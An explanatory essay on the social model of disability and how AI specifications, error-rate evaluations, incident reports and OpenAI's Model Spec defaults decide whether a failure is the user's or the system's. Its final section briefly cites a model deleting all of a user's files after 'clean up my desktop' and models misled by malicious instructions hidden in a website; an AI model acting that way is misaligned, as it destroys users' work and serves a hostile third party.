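# System Failure or User Failure: The Social Model of Disability and the Specification of AI Behavior

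## What does the social model of disability say, and how does it bear on AI?

The social model of disability is the view that people with impairments are disabled by barriers in their surroundings and institutions. Disabled activists in Britain developed the idea in the 1970s, mostly with jobs, housing, income and residential care in mind. It applies fairly directly to software.

Suppose a man who stammers dictates a message to his phone. He says "see you on Th-Th-Thursday", and the program prints "see you on the the Thursday". In his next message he blocks on a word, trying to speak but making no sound for two seconds. The program stops listening after a second and a half of silence, so it sends half a sentence.

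One account of this begins with the man, who has a speech disorder. Dictation needs clear speech, so he could slow down, see a therapist or type. Another account begins with the program, whose developers trained it mostly on fluent recordings and set the silence limit by how long fluent speakers pause. They could collect stammered speech, raise the limit, or add a button for the speaker to press when he has finished. Both accounts fit the facts, but they differ in whether they take the man or the program as given, and therefore in which one has to change.

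### Impairment and disability

The vocabulary for distinguishing these accounts comes from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a small organization that disabled people formed in Britain in September 1972. Its founder, Paul Hunt, had lived in a residential home in Hampshire where residents fought the authorities for control over their own lives. Hunt wrote to newspapers and magazines and at first proposed a "consumer group" to compare the forms of help then available and work out which left disabled people most in charge of their lives. The Disabled People's Archive recounts this proposal in its introduction to *Disability* (1981), an article by two UPIAS members.

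UPIAS distinguished impairment from disability, which ordinary English often treats as the same thing. It defined an impairment as a missing or defective limb, or a defect in some other part or mechanism of the body. Disability is the disadvantage that a society adds when it organizes itself with little or no thought for people who have impairments. *Counting on the Social Model of Disability* (McLaughlin and Kelly, 2005) quotes an illustration from the writer Jenny Morris, who says that her impairment is that she cannot walk and her disability is that architects are so fond of steps. UPIAS considered only physical impairments, but later writers extended the term to features of the mind. In that wider sense, the man's stammer is an impairment and the lost half of his message is a disability.

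The fullest early statement of the idea is *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), a summary, with commentaries, of a November 1975 meeting between UPIAS and the Disability Alliance, published by the two organizations. The Alliance was an umbrella body that campaigned for a comprehensive income for disabled people. Both sides had agreed beforehand that disability is "a situation, caused by social conditions", so UPIAS asked why the Alliance campaigned on income alone. UPIAS saw poverty as one symptom of exclusion from work, education, transport and housing, and argued that a campaign against poverty alone would leave the exclusion in place. Peter Townsend, speaking for the Alliance, replied that it had begun as an angry, improvised response to a weak government program in 1974, and that getting many organizations to agree on anything was a step forward.

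UPIAS cared about the cause of disability because, its speakers said, "where we direct our main energies" depended on it. From the start, the social model also came with a claim about who should get to describe the problem. UPIAS objected that some thirty experts had drawn up the Alliance's detailed income proposals before the Alliance had a constitution or had made sure that disabled people were involved. Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS argued that experts who speak for disabled people only entrench their disability.

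Mike Oliver, a disabled academic who taught social workers, later coined the name "social model" for the distinction that UPIAS had drawn (UK Disability History Month [UKDHM], 2019). He set out the two models in a 1983 book, *Social Work with Disabled People*, and later became the United Kingdom's first Professor of Disability Studies, according to a posthumous tribute by the Centre for Disability Studies, University of Leeds (2019).

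Oliver (1990) explained the two models in a talk to a medical workshop, *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*. The individual model places the problem of disability in the person and traces it to functional limitations or psychological losses. Oliver saw a "personal tragedy theory" behind this model, in which disability is a terrible accident that strikes unlucky people at random. The social model accepts that there is a problem but places it in society, which fails to provide suitable services or to take disabled people's needs into account when it organizes itself. These failures fall systematically on disabled people as a group.

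Most people now call the individual model the "medical model". Oliver disliked the phrase and told his audience that there was no such thing, because medicalization was only one part of a broader habit of looking for the problem in the person. "Individual model" is the more useful term for AI because developers can look for the problem in the user without treating it as medical, as they do when they advise users on a help page to speak more clearly.

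### Oliver's survey questions

Oliver's best-known demonstration is in his 1990 book *The Politics of Disablement*, where he rewrote questions from a British government survey of disabled people. The Office of Population Censuses and Surveys had carried out the survey in the mid-1980s, mainly to inform a review of disability benefits. Its interviewers asked what complaint caused the respondent's difficulty in holding, gripping or turning things. Oliver asked what defects in the design of everyday equipment, such as jars, bottles and tins, caused the difficulty.

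A person with the same hand and the same jar could answer the official question with "arthritis", which leads to a severity score and perhaps a payment, or Oliver's question with "the lid", which leads to whoever designs the packaging. Another official question asked people who had trouble understanding others whether a hearing problem was the main reason. Oliver's version asked whether the reason was other people's inability to communicate with them. The case of the man with the phone is the same, except that a dictation program takes the place of the other people.

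Oliver thought such interviews themselves did some harm. A disabled person who sits alone with an official and answers a long series of questions about health complaints may well come away believing that those complaints explain all their difficulties.

Oliver's questions are no more neutral as survey items than the government's, because they presuppose a defect in the jar just as the government's presupposed one in the hand. In *Social model of disability*, Rutherford, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested more usable questions for the Welsh Government, which adopted the social model in 2002. Participants reported any impairments and then any barriers they met, once by area of life (health care, public spaces and so on) and once by type of barrier. They also answered the standard questions based on the Equality Act 2010, the British discrimination law, whose definition of disability follows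 the medical model.

Of 2,507 people across the UK, 30.8% were disabled under the legal definition. Another 'barrier-based' approach counted people who had an impairment and also faced barriers. By this approach, 27.4% were disabled when barriers were measured by area of life, and 28.2% when they were measured by type. These totals are close, but they partly describe different people. Only 374 participants were disabled under all three definitions, while 247 were disabled only under the legal definition and 161 only under the two barrier-based ones. Together, the last two groups outnumber the first.

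Some of that mismatch may come from the order of the questions. Most of the 161 had answered the barrier questions first, and Rutherford and colleagues think this may have affected their answers to the legal ones. That possibility makes it harder to get a reliable count, but it is also modest evidence for Oliver's suspicion that the way officials ask about disability changes what people report about themselves.

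### Where AI developers answer the same question

AI developers and the people who oversee them rarely ask Oliver's question aloud. They answer it anyway, in at least three kinds of document.

A specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave, which a developer uses to train and judge the model. The main example is the Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes for its own models. Much of a specification consists of defaults, which are what the model does unless told otherwise, and writing a default requires some assumptions about the user. If the default is to read an odd message in its most common sense, a person who writes unusually must learn to write differently or accept being misread. If the default is to ask when the wording is unclear, the model does some of the adapting. Whoever writes the default decides who adapts to whom, quite possibly without noticing.

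An evaluation is a test that scores a model's behavior or abilities on chosen inputs. For dictation the usual score is the word error rate. Testers compare the program's output with a reference transcript, count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference transcript of the man's first message reads "see you on Thursday", the program has added two words to a four-word message. Its error rate is 50%, and the testers have attributed the failure to the program. But they might instead discard the recording as unclear speech, as they would one with a truck going past. The failure then doesn't count toward the program's error rate, and the testers have treated the stammer as a flaw in the data.

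An incident report is a structured record of a harm or near-harm involving an AI system and its supposed causes. Suppose the half-sentence that the phone sent was a request for urgent help, and the friend who received it could not understand it. Whoever fills in the report could enter the cause as "user has a speech impairment" or "silence limit too short for users who stammer". Both are accurate, but an engineer who later searches the records for design faults will find the report only if the silence limit was entered as the cause.

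The man is an atypical user, meaning a person whose body, language, cognition, mental state or circumstances differ from those that a system's developers designed or tested for. Disabled people are the main case, but the term also covers someone writing in a third language or someone who opens a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Whether a person is atypical depends on the system, so the same man is atypical for the dictation program but typical for a keyboard.

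Someone who asks "Whose failure was it?" may want to know what produced the failure (the cause), who is to blame for it (the fault), or who should now change something (the duty to fix), and the answers can differ. In the dictation case, the block and the silence limit together produced the half-sentence, since the whole message would have gone through if either had been absent. Perhaps nobody is to blame, if an engineer chose the limit in good faith from the available recordings. The duty to fix still falls fairly naturally on the developer, because the developer can change the limit for every user at once and the man cannot stop stammering at will.

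UPIAS argued directly from the cause of disability to where effort should go. Oliver placed the cause in society but separated it from blame. He told the workshop that his criticism was not a personal attack on doctors, who were "trapped in a set of social relations" that their training had not equipped them for. Britain's Equality Act defines a disabled person by their condition and its effects, much as the individual model would, but still requires employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments. A duty to fix can therefore exist without agreement on cause, which is useful because scholars dispute whether the cause of a disability ever lies wholly in the person or wholly in society.

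### One application, three definitions

*Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and Alharbi, 2023) uses two hypothetical applications to examine how much difference a definition of disability could make to an AI system. The first is a healthcare tool that searches all of a person's records for information relevant to the next decisions about their care, for the person and their clinician to discuss. The second finds evidence of eligibility in a benefits applicant's records and shows it to a human assessor. The running example is an imagined group of people with spinal cord injuries who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

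They then designed each tool under three models of disability. The medical model treats disability as an attribute of the person, something a doctor can diagnose. Under the social model it arises from situations and environments. The relational model, which they take from the scholar Alison Kafer, treats disability as something people experience through their relationships with others, and as a shared political identity, so that community support and political power come into view. For a tool that pulls the key points out of a single note in someone's file, Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest how each model might change what the designers look for and where they look:

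| Model | What counts as a key point | Records the designers might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical findings and treatments | Primary care |
| Social | Environmental factors and functional limitations | Occupational therapy |
| Relational | People and services | Social work |

The differences grow as the design gets more detailed. The medical version of the healthcare tool checks measurements and movement data for patterns that go with known conditions, and searches written reports for mentions of those conditions. The relational version goes through records of service use to see what the person can get and what they are shut out of.

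Each version benefits different people. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe someone with diagnosed chronic pain who meets the medical criteria but, with good medication and support, may face very little disablement in daily life. Someone with severe arthritis whose surroundings demand a lot of walking may face a great deal of disablement and still lack the diagnosis needed to qualify for benefits.

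Designers cannot always choose freely between definitions of disability, because the available data already reflect one. A physical therapy record may sort patients by how intensive a treatment the clinician thinks would help, which is a medical judgment. A questionnaire item about difficulty with activities around the home fits the social model better. If an agency collects information about curb cuts and stairs only from people who already receive benefits, it has none for first-time applicants. Where the records contain nothing about homes or communities, a team that wants to use the social model must first get someone else to change what they collect.

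Nobody built any of these speculative designs or tested them on real applicants, so they make it plausible that a definition could shape a system this much but don't show how often that happens. Newman-Griffis and colleagues also use a milder social model than Oliver's. They see disability as emerging from the interaction between a person and an environment, whereas Oliver located it entirely in society.

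Their argument does expose a gap in ordinary testing. Developers often score a tool like this by its recall, the share of relevant items it found, and its precision, the share of returned items that were relevant. The medical version of the benefits tool could find every diagnosis in an applicant's file, return nothing else, and score 100% on both. Missing the stairs outside the applicant's front door would not lower either score, because the designers had decided what counted as relevant before anyone wrote the test.

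## Can a failure be located on one side at all?

At his boldest, Oliver wrote that disability is "wholly and exclusively social". Samaha (2007) quotes the line in *What Good Is the Social Model of Disability?* and thinks it goes too far. The matching claim about AI would be that when a dictation program garbles a stammered message, the failure lies wholly in the program. Dictation is a good way to test that claim because testers can count the errors and change either the speaker or the program while keeping the other the same.

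### Dividing 25 points

Suppose testers try two dictation systems on two speakers and get these word error rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Typical speaker | Speaker who stammers |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 30% |
| System B | 5% | 10% |

The error rate is 25 points higher for the stammering speaker on A than for the typical speaker on B. The testers can divide this gap between the speaker and the system by changing one at a time. If they change the speaker first, the error rate on B rises from 5% to 10%, so the speaker accounts for 5 points. Switching from B to A then raises the rate from 10% to 30%, so the system accounts for 20.

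But they could also swap the system first. The error rate then stays at 5%, because both systems have that rate with the typical speaker. Changing the speaker next raises it to 30%, so the speaker accounts for all 25 points.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because 20 of the 25 points appear only when someone who stammers uses system A, and each calculation counts those points toward whichever change the testers make last.

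A common way out is to average the two orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among members who contributed unequally, and each member's share is now called the Shapley value. Here it gives:

Speaker = ½ × (5 + 25) = 15 points

System = ½ × (20 + 0) = 10 points

Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing. With only two factors, though, the rule cuts the shared 20 points in half. That equal split is a convention, since nothing about the man, the program or the recordings shows that half of the overlap is his.

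The split also depends on what the testers compare A with. Before B existed, they could only have compared the two speakers on A, and they would have attributed all 25 points to the stammer. If they now replace B as the reference with a new system C, which has a 5% error rate with both speakers, the averages become 12.5 points each. The man and system A are the same throughout. Samaha makes a similar point about eyeglasses. Poor sight itself probably accounted for more of people's disadvantage before glasses existed than afterward.

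The useful comparison for an engineer is down the right-hand column of the table. Replacing A with B removes 20 points of error for this speaker, however anyone divides the 25 points.

### The part that stays with the person

On system B, the man who stammers still gets twice as many errors as the typical speaker. Disabled scholars who criticize the social model often start from difficulties like this, which remain after other people have made the obvious changes. In *The social model of disability*, Shakespeare and Watson (2001) argued that British disability studies should move beyond the model. They objected to its treatment of impairment, its sharp division between impairment and disability, and its account of identity, and they proposed starting from the body instead. Tom Shakespeare told Times Higher Education that disabled people have "medical and psychological issues as well as the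 social barriers ...".

Pain is the usual example. *Criptiquing Disability Models*, an article on nursing practice, points out that a person with chronic pain would find it hard to engage with the world even in a fully accessible society. Samaha adds constant hallucinations, which even the most isolated person could suffer. He also quotes the disabled writer Liz Crow, who says that most disabled people cannot pretend with any conviction that their impairments are irrelevant. But Crow also wrote that the social model had given her an understanding of her life, and that she "clung to it".

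Defenders reply that the model never denied any of this. Adam and Koutsoklenis (2023), in *Who needs the social model of disability?*, note that Oliver co-wrote two books about living with an impairment, one on spinal cord injury and one on aging with a disability. They argue that he and his colleagues set individual impairments aside on purpose, because earlier writing about impairment had produced "compassionate biography" and organizing by type of impairment had kept disabled people from acting together. Oliver later complained that British local authorities were using the differences between disabled people to cut services, and that many authorities helped only people whose needs they graded "critical". Carol Thomas, in *Disability: getting it "right"*, accuses Shakespeare of presenting the whole field as too crude to analyze the effects of impairment, although its scholars had written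 a good deal about them.

This seems fair as history. But Oliver conceded, in a passage that Samaha quotes, that the social model is "not an attempt to deal with the personal restrictions of impairment". So both sides agree that the model leaves these restrictions out, but they disagree about how much attention the restrictions deserve.

When a man who stutters blocks on a word while dictating, no program can determine from the silence alone whether he has finished. Developers can make the program wait longer, which also delays fluent speakers, or add a button, which he then has to press. They can shift the burden and make it much smaller, but they probably can't remove it.

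In a later book, Shakespeare also attacked the distinction between impairment and disability. Edwards defends it against three of Shakespeare's arguments in *The impairment/disability distinction*. Shakespeare had written that there can be no impairment without society. Edwards imagines humans who live as lone hunters, and says that one of them with a single leg would still lack something that nearly all humans have. Shakespeare had also pointed out that war, poverty and malnutrition cause many impairments. Edwards agrees, but replies that if malnutrition damages a person's optic nerve, the impairment is the damaged nerve, whatever caused it. Shakespeare's third argument is that a society decides what counts as an impairment. Edwards answers that an impairment can exist before a society recognizes it, just as a gold bar buried in sand exists before the tide uncovers it.

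These answers work well for impairments of the legs or optic nerves. They rely on a World Health Organization definition, which treats an impairment as a loss or a significant variation from statistical norms. For speech, someone has to decide whose speech sets the norm. Developers of dictation software set their own norm when they choose the training recordings. A fluent speaker with a strong regional accent may sound very different from those recordings without having an impairment by anyone's definition. So even if Edwards is right, his distinction won't separate the people an AI system works for from those it doesn't.

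### Desert islands and submarines

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the social model from outside disability studies, in a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He takes literally its proponents' claim that society, not impairment, disables people, and offers counterexamples. A blind person alone on a desert island is worse off than a sighted person there, even though no society is present to disable them. Vic Finkelstein had cited Lord Nelson, who won naval battles with one working eye, to argue that the navy of Finkelstein's own day had no good reason to exclude disabled people. Alexander replies that a submarine's corridors are too narrow for a wheelchair and would be enormously expensive to widen.

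Alexander also denies that failing to remove a problem is the same as causing it. If he assaults a passerby, he says, he caused the assault, and the police merely failed to prevent it. Similarly, he argues, paraplegia prevents a paraplegic person from climbing Mount Everest, and society has merely made a reasonable choice not to spend a trillion dollars on a ramp. He prefers what he calls an interactionist model, in which disability comes from disease and society together. Under this model, people may treat the disease, change the surroundings or do both.

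The LessWrong user DirectedEvolution replied that Alexander had misread the model by ignoring its special meanings of "impairment" and "disability", and that most of the absurd consequences go away once a reader distinguishes the two. Astral Codex Ten quoted the reply in a follow-up post, along with comments from readers. One commenter, KTGeorge, wrote that the social model calls for removing disability by social means but doesn't stop doctors from treating impairments, whereas Alexander had claimed that it would forbid cataract surgery. Another, Michelle Taylor, wrote that disability activists in practice count access to medical treatment as an accommodation if the disabled person wants it.

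Alexander answered that he understood the word "impairment" and had used it eleven times. He said that an impairment can be bad apart from anything society does, and that the new definition of "disability" gets its persuasive force from the old one.

Much of this dispute is about words. By UPIAS's definition, the blind islander has an impairment but no disability, which is true but leaves open how hard her life is. In ordinary English she is plainly disabled. The commenter Sarah Constantin suggested that the islander might not mind being blind if she had never heard that people are supposed to see. Alexander's grandmother, who was blind for her last thirty years, had free audiobooks from the Library of Congress but still wished that she could see again.

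The desert island example is less useful for AI, because dictation errors can't occur without a dictation program. Alexander's distinction between causing a problem and failing to solve it is more useful. He observes that the first spaceships, which only sighted people could pilot, left blind people no less able to reach space than before. Likewise, a new dictation program that works only for fluent speakers leaves a man who stammers still typing his messages. But suppose his bank replaces the keypad menu on its phone line with a voice agent that can't understand him. He can no longer check his balance by phone, though his stammer hasn't changed. The bank has caused this problem by taking away a service he could use.

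One commenter, a biomedical researcher called organoid, treats the social model as a moderately strong starting assumption. When told that wheelchair users don't work in wet labs because they can't reach the benches, organoid first looks for a reasonably cheap change to the lab, and accepts that sometimes there is none. This seems the most defensible way to apply the model to AI, where it means checking the right-hand column of the table before blaming the speaker.

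### Views that start from the combination

The World Health Organization adopted a combined view in its *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF) in 2001. *With or without us?*, an audit of disability research in southern Africa, describes the ICF as a bridge between the two older models because it covers both the impairment and the surroundings, which may help or hinder a person. The ICF distinguishes what someone can do in a standard environment (capacity) from what they do in their actual one (performance). If system B is the standard environment and the man's phone runs system A, his capacity is a 10% error rate and his performance is a 30% error rate. The difference shows how much a better environment could help, although someone still has to choose which environment counts as standard.

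The preamble to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in December 2006, describes disability as the result of an interaction between people with impairments and the barriers around them. Governments that join the convention must take appropriate measures to give disabled people equal access to, among other things, information and communications. The drafters evidently saw no contradiction in placing the duties on one side when the cause involves both.

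Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a scholar of literature and disability, proposed the term "misfit" in a 2011 essay for a problem that arises when two things are put together. A square peg and a round hole, for example, are each fine alone but don't fit each other. The term suits the dictation case because it applies to both the regional accent and the stammer, and can be used without a theory of impairment.

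Some defenders of the social model distrust this even-handedness. Adam and Koutsoklenis argue that people who design policies will not question their own standards unless challenged, and that challenging them takes collective action against identifiable social causes. In a comment to Alexander, Michelle Taylor wrote that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had used the "biopsychosocial" model, Alexander's preferred label for the combined view, to deny people benefits on the grounds that they could overcome their impairments. That is one commenter's account, but there is a real risk that when a failure has two causes, an institution will act only on the one that requires no change from it.

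The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes asks whether disability is bad for people, which is a separate question from what causes it. She argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", a way of having a minority body. A review of *The Minority Body* explains that, on this view, disability can affect well-being but is not in general likely to make people worse off once prejudice is removed. A disability can be bad in some respect or for some period without making a life worse overall. Carter (2023), in *Minority Minds*, adds that by Barnes's own account some disabilities will frustrate some life plans. A 30% error rate in dictation is bad for a man with a stammer who wants to dictate a message, but it isn't evidence that his life would go better without the stammer, so it cannot by itself show that he is the one who should change.

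In all of these views, the person really has the feature. Livesley (2025), in *Disability as Subordination*, drops that condition and defines disabled people as those whom others subordinate in the belief that they have features of a defective body. Samaha sets mistaken beliefs of this kind aside as probably rare, but such mistakes may be more common with AI systems that infer a user's state. A fraud detector that treats long pauses as a sign of lying will penalize a nervous but fluent speaker along with the man who stammers.

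### Why a cause does not settle a duty

Samaha accepts that surroundings help to cause disadvantage. His objection is that nothing follows from this about what anyone should do. He lists five people who cannot get through a door, each because of some trait of theirs combined with something other people did:

- A woman murdered her husband for the insurance money, and the state locked her up.
- An employer turned away a dark-skinned applicant because its customers prefer to deal with lighter-skinned people.
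- Another employer turned away a Catholic because it hates Catholics.
- A man needs a wheelchair after riding a motorcycle negligently, and the building has stairs.
- Someone whose genes prevent walking faces the same stairs.

Almost nobody would demand that society release all five. The causal structure is the same in each case, so a moral premise must distinguish them.

Voice recognition provides a similar pair of cases. A bank's voice check rejects two callers, first a fraudster and then the account holder, whose voice changed after throat surgery. Both rejections result from the caller's voice and the way the system compares it with a stored recording. An interactional account describes both correctly but does not show that only the second is a failure.

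Samaha holds that a persuasive argument for changing the surroundings has to show that the disadvantage matters morally, that it has an identifiable social cause, that this cause is unjustified, and that removing it is feasible and worth the cost. The social model helps with the second step. "Disadvantage" also needs defining, because a person can be doing well in absolute terms and still be worse off than they would be without an impairment. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the law did not entitle a pupil with a hearing impairment to a sign language interpreter. She was doing better than the average student but missing much of what her teachers said. The stammering speaker on system B is in a similar position. An error rate of 10% may be low enough for sending messages, but it is double the rate other people get.

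Samaha considers two replies. The first is that people only look for social causes because they already care about changing society, so the model already includes the moral premise. He agrees that this is often why people look, but someone else can accept their causal claim and reject their aims. The second is that activists developed the model as part of a campaign for change, and it makes little sense apart from that campaign. Samaha answers that the activists also wanted to persuade outsiders, who will ask about costs and competing needs.

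The social model does have one important effect for Samaha. It removes the excuse that a disadvantage is natural and nobody could have prevented it. If everyone already agrees that avoidable disadvantages of some kind should be removed, showing that a disadvantage of that kind is avoidable settles the argument. In AI the excuse is often "the model just can't understand him", and system B is enough to refute it. Samaha also thinks that what causes a disadvantage may affect who should decide, since doctors are not the only relevant experts if the surroundings matter.

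David Wasserman, a philosopher whom Samaha discusses, argues that society might owe a person help even if their impairment came entirely from nature. In his view, the obligation depends on how much the help burdens other people and how intrusive or undignified it is for the recipient.

### Rules for deciding who should fix it

If the cause of a failure doesn't determine who must fix it, some other rule has to. One obvious candidate gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Lawyers call this least-cost avoidance, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it for accident law around 1970.

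Suppose a hundred clinics use the same voice agent to book appointments, and each has forty patients who stammer and whom the agent keeps cutting off. The patients could ask someone else to call for them. At ten calls a year, twenty minutes of extra trouble per call and £15 an hour, that costs each clinic's patients £2,000 a year in total. A clinic could add a keypad menu, or the developer could retrain the speech system. If every fix works equally well, the invented costs are:

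| Who changes something | For one clinic | For all hundred clinics |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | £2,000 a year | £200,000 a year |
| The clinics | £3,000 once | £300,000 once |
| The developer | £150,000 once | £150,000 once |

A clinic manager who looks one year ahead would leave the duty with the patients. Over two years, the keypad is cheaper. Across all hundred clinics, a change by the developer is cheapest from the start. The rule therefore gives three answers, depending on how many years and clinics the person applying it considers. Considering all the clinics suits software best, because one change by the developer reaches every clinic.

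The table also leaves out the patient's loss of privacy, which Wasserman would count. A patient who has a relative call the clinic must tell that relative why he needs the appointment, and the figure of £15 an hour doesn't include that loss.

Another possible rule gives the duty to whoever could foresee the harm. The developer knows about the silence limit and could have tested it with people who stammer, while a clinic may not know that the limit exists. But the patient has dealt with phone systems all his life and probably foresees the trouble better than either of them. Taken literally, the rule would give him the duty, and it would excuse a developer who avoided finding out. A workable version has to depend on what each party should have foreseen and could reasonably have prevented. That requires a standard for how much testing is enough, which again has to take cost into account.

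A third possible rule is that those who profit should pay. The clinics save on receptionists and the developer collects fees, so both would owe something. Now suppose volunteers wrote the speech system and gave it away. They can still fix it for half of what the clinics would spend on keypads, so least-cost avoidance gives them the duty to fix it, but under the profit rule they owe nothing because they earn nothing from it.

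Samaha also discusses corrective justice, under which wrongdoers must repair the wrongs they commit. If an engineer chose the silence limit in good faith, there may be no wrongdoer, and the patients are left with the problem. A rule based on wrongdoing could also count against a user, as with Samaha's negligent motorcyclist. Suppose one caller slurs his words because he is drunk and another because she has had a stroke. Someone who cares about personal responsibility may think the developer owes something only to the caller who had the stroke. Under least-cost avoidance the difference hardly matters, since the same retraining would help both callers and the system may be unable to tell them apart.

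Some of these conflicts ease if one party makes the change and another pays for it. In the volunteers' case, the hundred clinics could cover the £150,000 retraining by contributing £1,500 each, which is half the price of a keypad menu.

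## What kind of user does a written specification assume?

OpenAI released the first version of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. The models don't fully follow the document yet. In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

Readers usually have to infer what a specification assumes about its users, but OpenAI (2025) stated part of this explicitly. In the October 27, 2025 version of its specification, it told the model to assume, in general, that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". How much this assumption affects an atypical user depends partly on what can override it.

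### Levels of authority

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec or the conversation a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Root instructions and OpenAI's system messages |
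| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; the app developer can also explicitly change the defaults |
| User | The person using the application, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; the user can also explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

"Developer" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, so "app developer" is clearer. An example is a company that builds a booking agent for clinics on top of OpenAI's model.

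OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, where context or the user's history can override them if the model interprets those cues correctly. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. A user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks, which is harder for some people than for others because they have to know the default exists and put the request into words.

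OpenAI also gives app developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". This is a weak safeguard for small groups. A clinic might have forty patients who stammer. They did not choose its booking agent, and few of them would change doctors because of it.

OpenAI gives a practical reason for having defaults. Someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or just something that runs. The model could in theory work out which one they want from general principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical to do on the fly and thinks it would make the model less predictable. OpenAI also concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

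### The average, reasonable human being

The sentence about the average human being comes from a section called "Assume best intentions", which lists three assumptions for interpreting ambiguous instructions. OpenAI pairs the first with an instruction to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". The other two are that the user means well and that people have a weak preference for things like kindness and truth. The first draft of the Model Spec listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its defaults, as Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recorded at the time. The 2025 text still calls for questions in several places, but this section emphasizes avoiding them.

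The section is labeled root, which normally means no user can override it. But OpenAI adds that the three assumptions are only defaults and must never override instructions from "higher levels of the chain of command". No level is higher than root, so this can't be quite what OpenAI meant. Presumably the assistant should help a user who states an unusual goal to pursue it.

The sentence concerns what people want rather than how they express it. The man who stammers wants his message to reach his friend, like anyone else who dictates one. Someone who asks about mortgages in broken English probably wants what other people want from mortgage advice. Assuming ordinary goals protects users like these, because it discourages the model from treating an odd message as a sign of an odd purpose.

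Assuming a typical user works against people whose goals are unusual. Suppose a woman pastes in a soup recipe and writes, "Make this healthier." She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a condition in which the heart races when a person stands up, and her doctor has told her to eat more salt. The model cuts the salt in half because most people who write this would be happy with less.

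A question would have prevented this, but it would also have cost everyone else some time. Say that 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them want something other than the usual changes. A question costs each person 10 seconds, and a wrong guess costs 3 minutes to notice and correct. (These numbers are invented.) Asking everyone costs 10,000 seconds in total, while guessing costs 20 × 180 = 3,600 seconds. More generally, if p is the chance that the usual reading is right, E is the cost of a wrong guess and Q is the cost of a question, the model should ask when

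(1 − p) × E > Q

Here the left side is 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 seconds, which is less than 10, so the model should guess. It should ask only if a wrong guess would waste more than 500 seconds.

This calculation counts every lost second equally, no matter who loses it. Over 50 such requests, each person would lose 500 seconds to questions. If wrong guesses fell at random, each person would get about one and lose 180 seconds, so guessing would be better for everyone. But the woman with POTS wants more salt every time. If the model never adjusts to her, she loses 50 × 180 = 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours, while most people lose nothing. An average-user default can therefore minimize the total time lost while concentrating that loss on the same few people.

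### The case for the default

The strongest practical argument for the default is that people can learn it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about how the company writes the document, explains that defaults let people anticipate what the model will do without writing their own instructions every time. This helps atypical users too. Once the woman with POTS knows that the model takes "healthier" to mean less salt, she can write "more salt" or save a standing instruction. If the model's interpretation varied from day to day, she wouldn't know in advance what to correct.

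Answering a question may also take some people much longer than my invented 10 seconds. A person who types with an eye tracker may need a minute or more, so a model that asks often could be worst for the people its questions are supposed to help. OpenAI points out another problem in its rules for agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. If an agent asks for confirmation of trivial things, users may get into the habit of approving everything, including the one request they should stop.

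The other argument is that departing from the average risks stereotyping users. To do so, the model has to guess who is writing, often from little evidence. Misspellings might come from dyslexia, writing in a third language or a cracked screen. If the model responded to them with simpler answers and extra questions, it would patronize many people who wanted neither. OpenAI also notes that the model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. Treating similar messages similarly at least guards against acting on bad guesses.

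These are good reasons to start from an average user when the model knows nothing else, but they are weaker once it knows something about the actual user. If the woman's earlier messages suggest a 50% chance that she wants more salt, the expected time lost by guessing rises from 3.6 seconds to 90, and the model should ask. If she has mentioned her doctor's advice, it can add the salt without asking.

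How much an opt-out helps users also depends on how carefully the company maintains the alternative to the default. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened one model's standard "thinking time", the time it spends reasoning before it answers, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the same update accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which is meant for people who want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored it on February 4.

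### Where the risk categories put a failure

The first of the 2025 Model Spec's three broad categories of risk, "misaligned goals", covers cases in which the model pursues the wrong objective. OpenAI's example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and a model that deletes all the files. Although the user's phrase was ambiguous, OpenAI treats the misunderstanding as the model's failure rather than as a badly worded request. The remedies it lists are all things for the model to do, such as working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking. Oliver would probably have approved of this approach. The category also includes models that a third party has misled, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website.

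In an "execution error", the model understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. OpenAI again attributes the failure to the model. But one of its remedies is to give users the information they need to make their own decisions, which leaves some of the checking to them. A user who has trouble reading a long answer may be less able to catch the wrong dose.

"Harmful instructions" are different because the problem starts with the user's or app developer's request. The model could cause harm simply by doing as it was told, so the remedy is to refuse or give a limited, safe answer.

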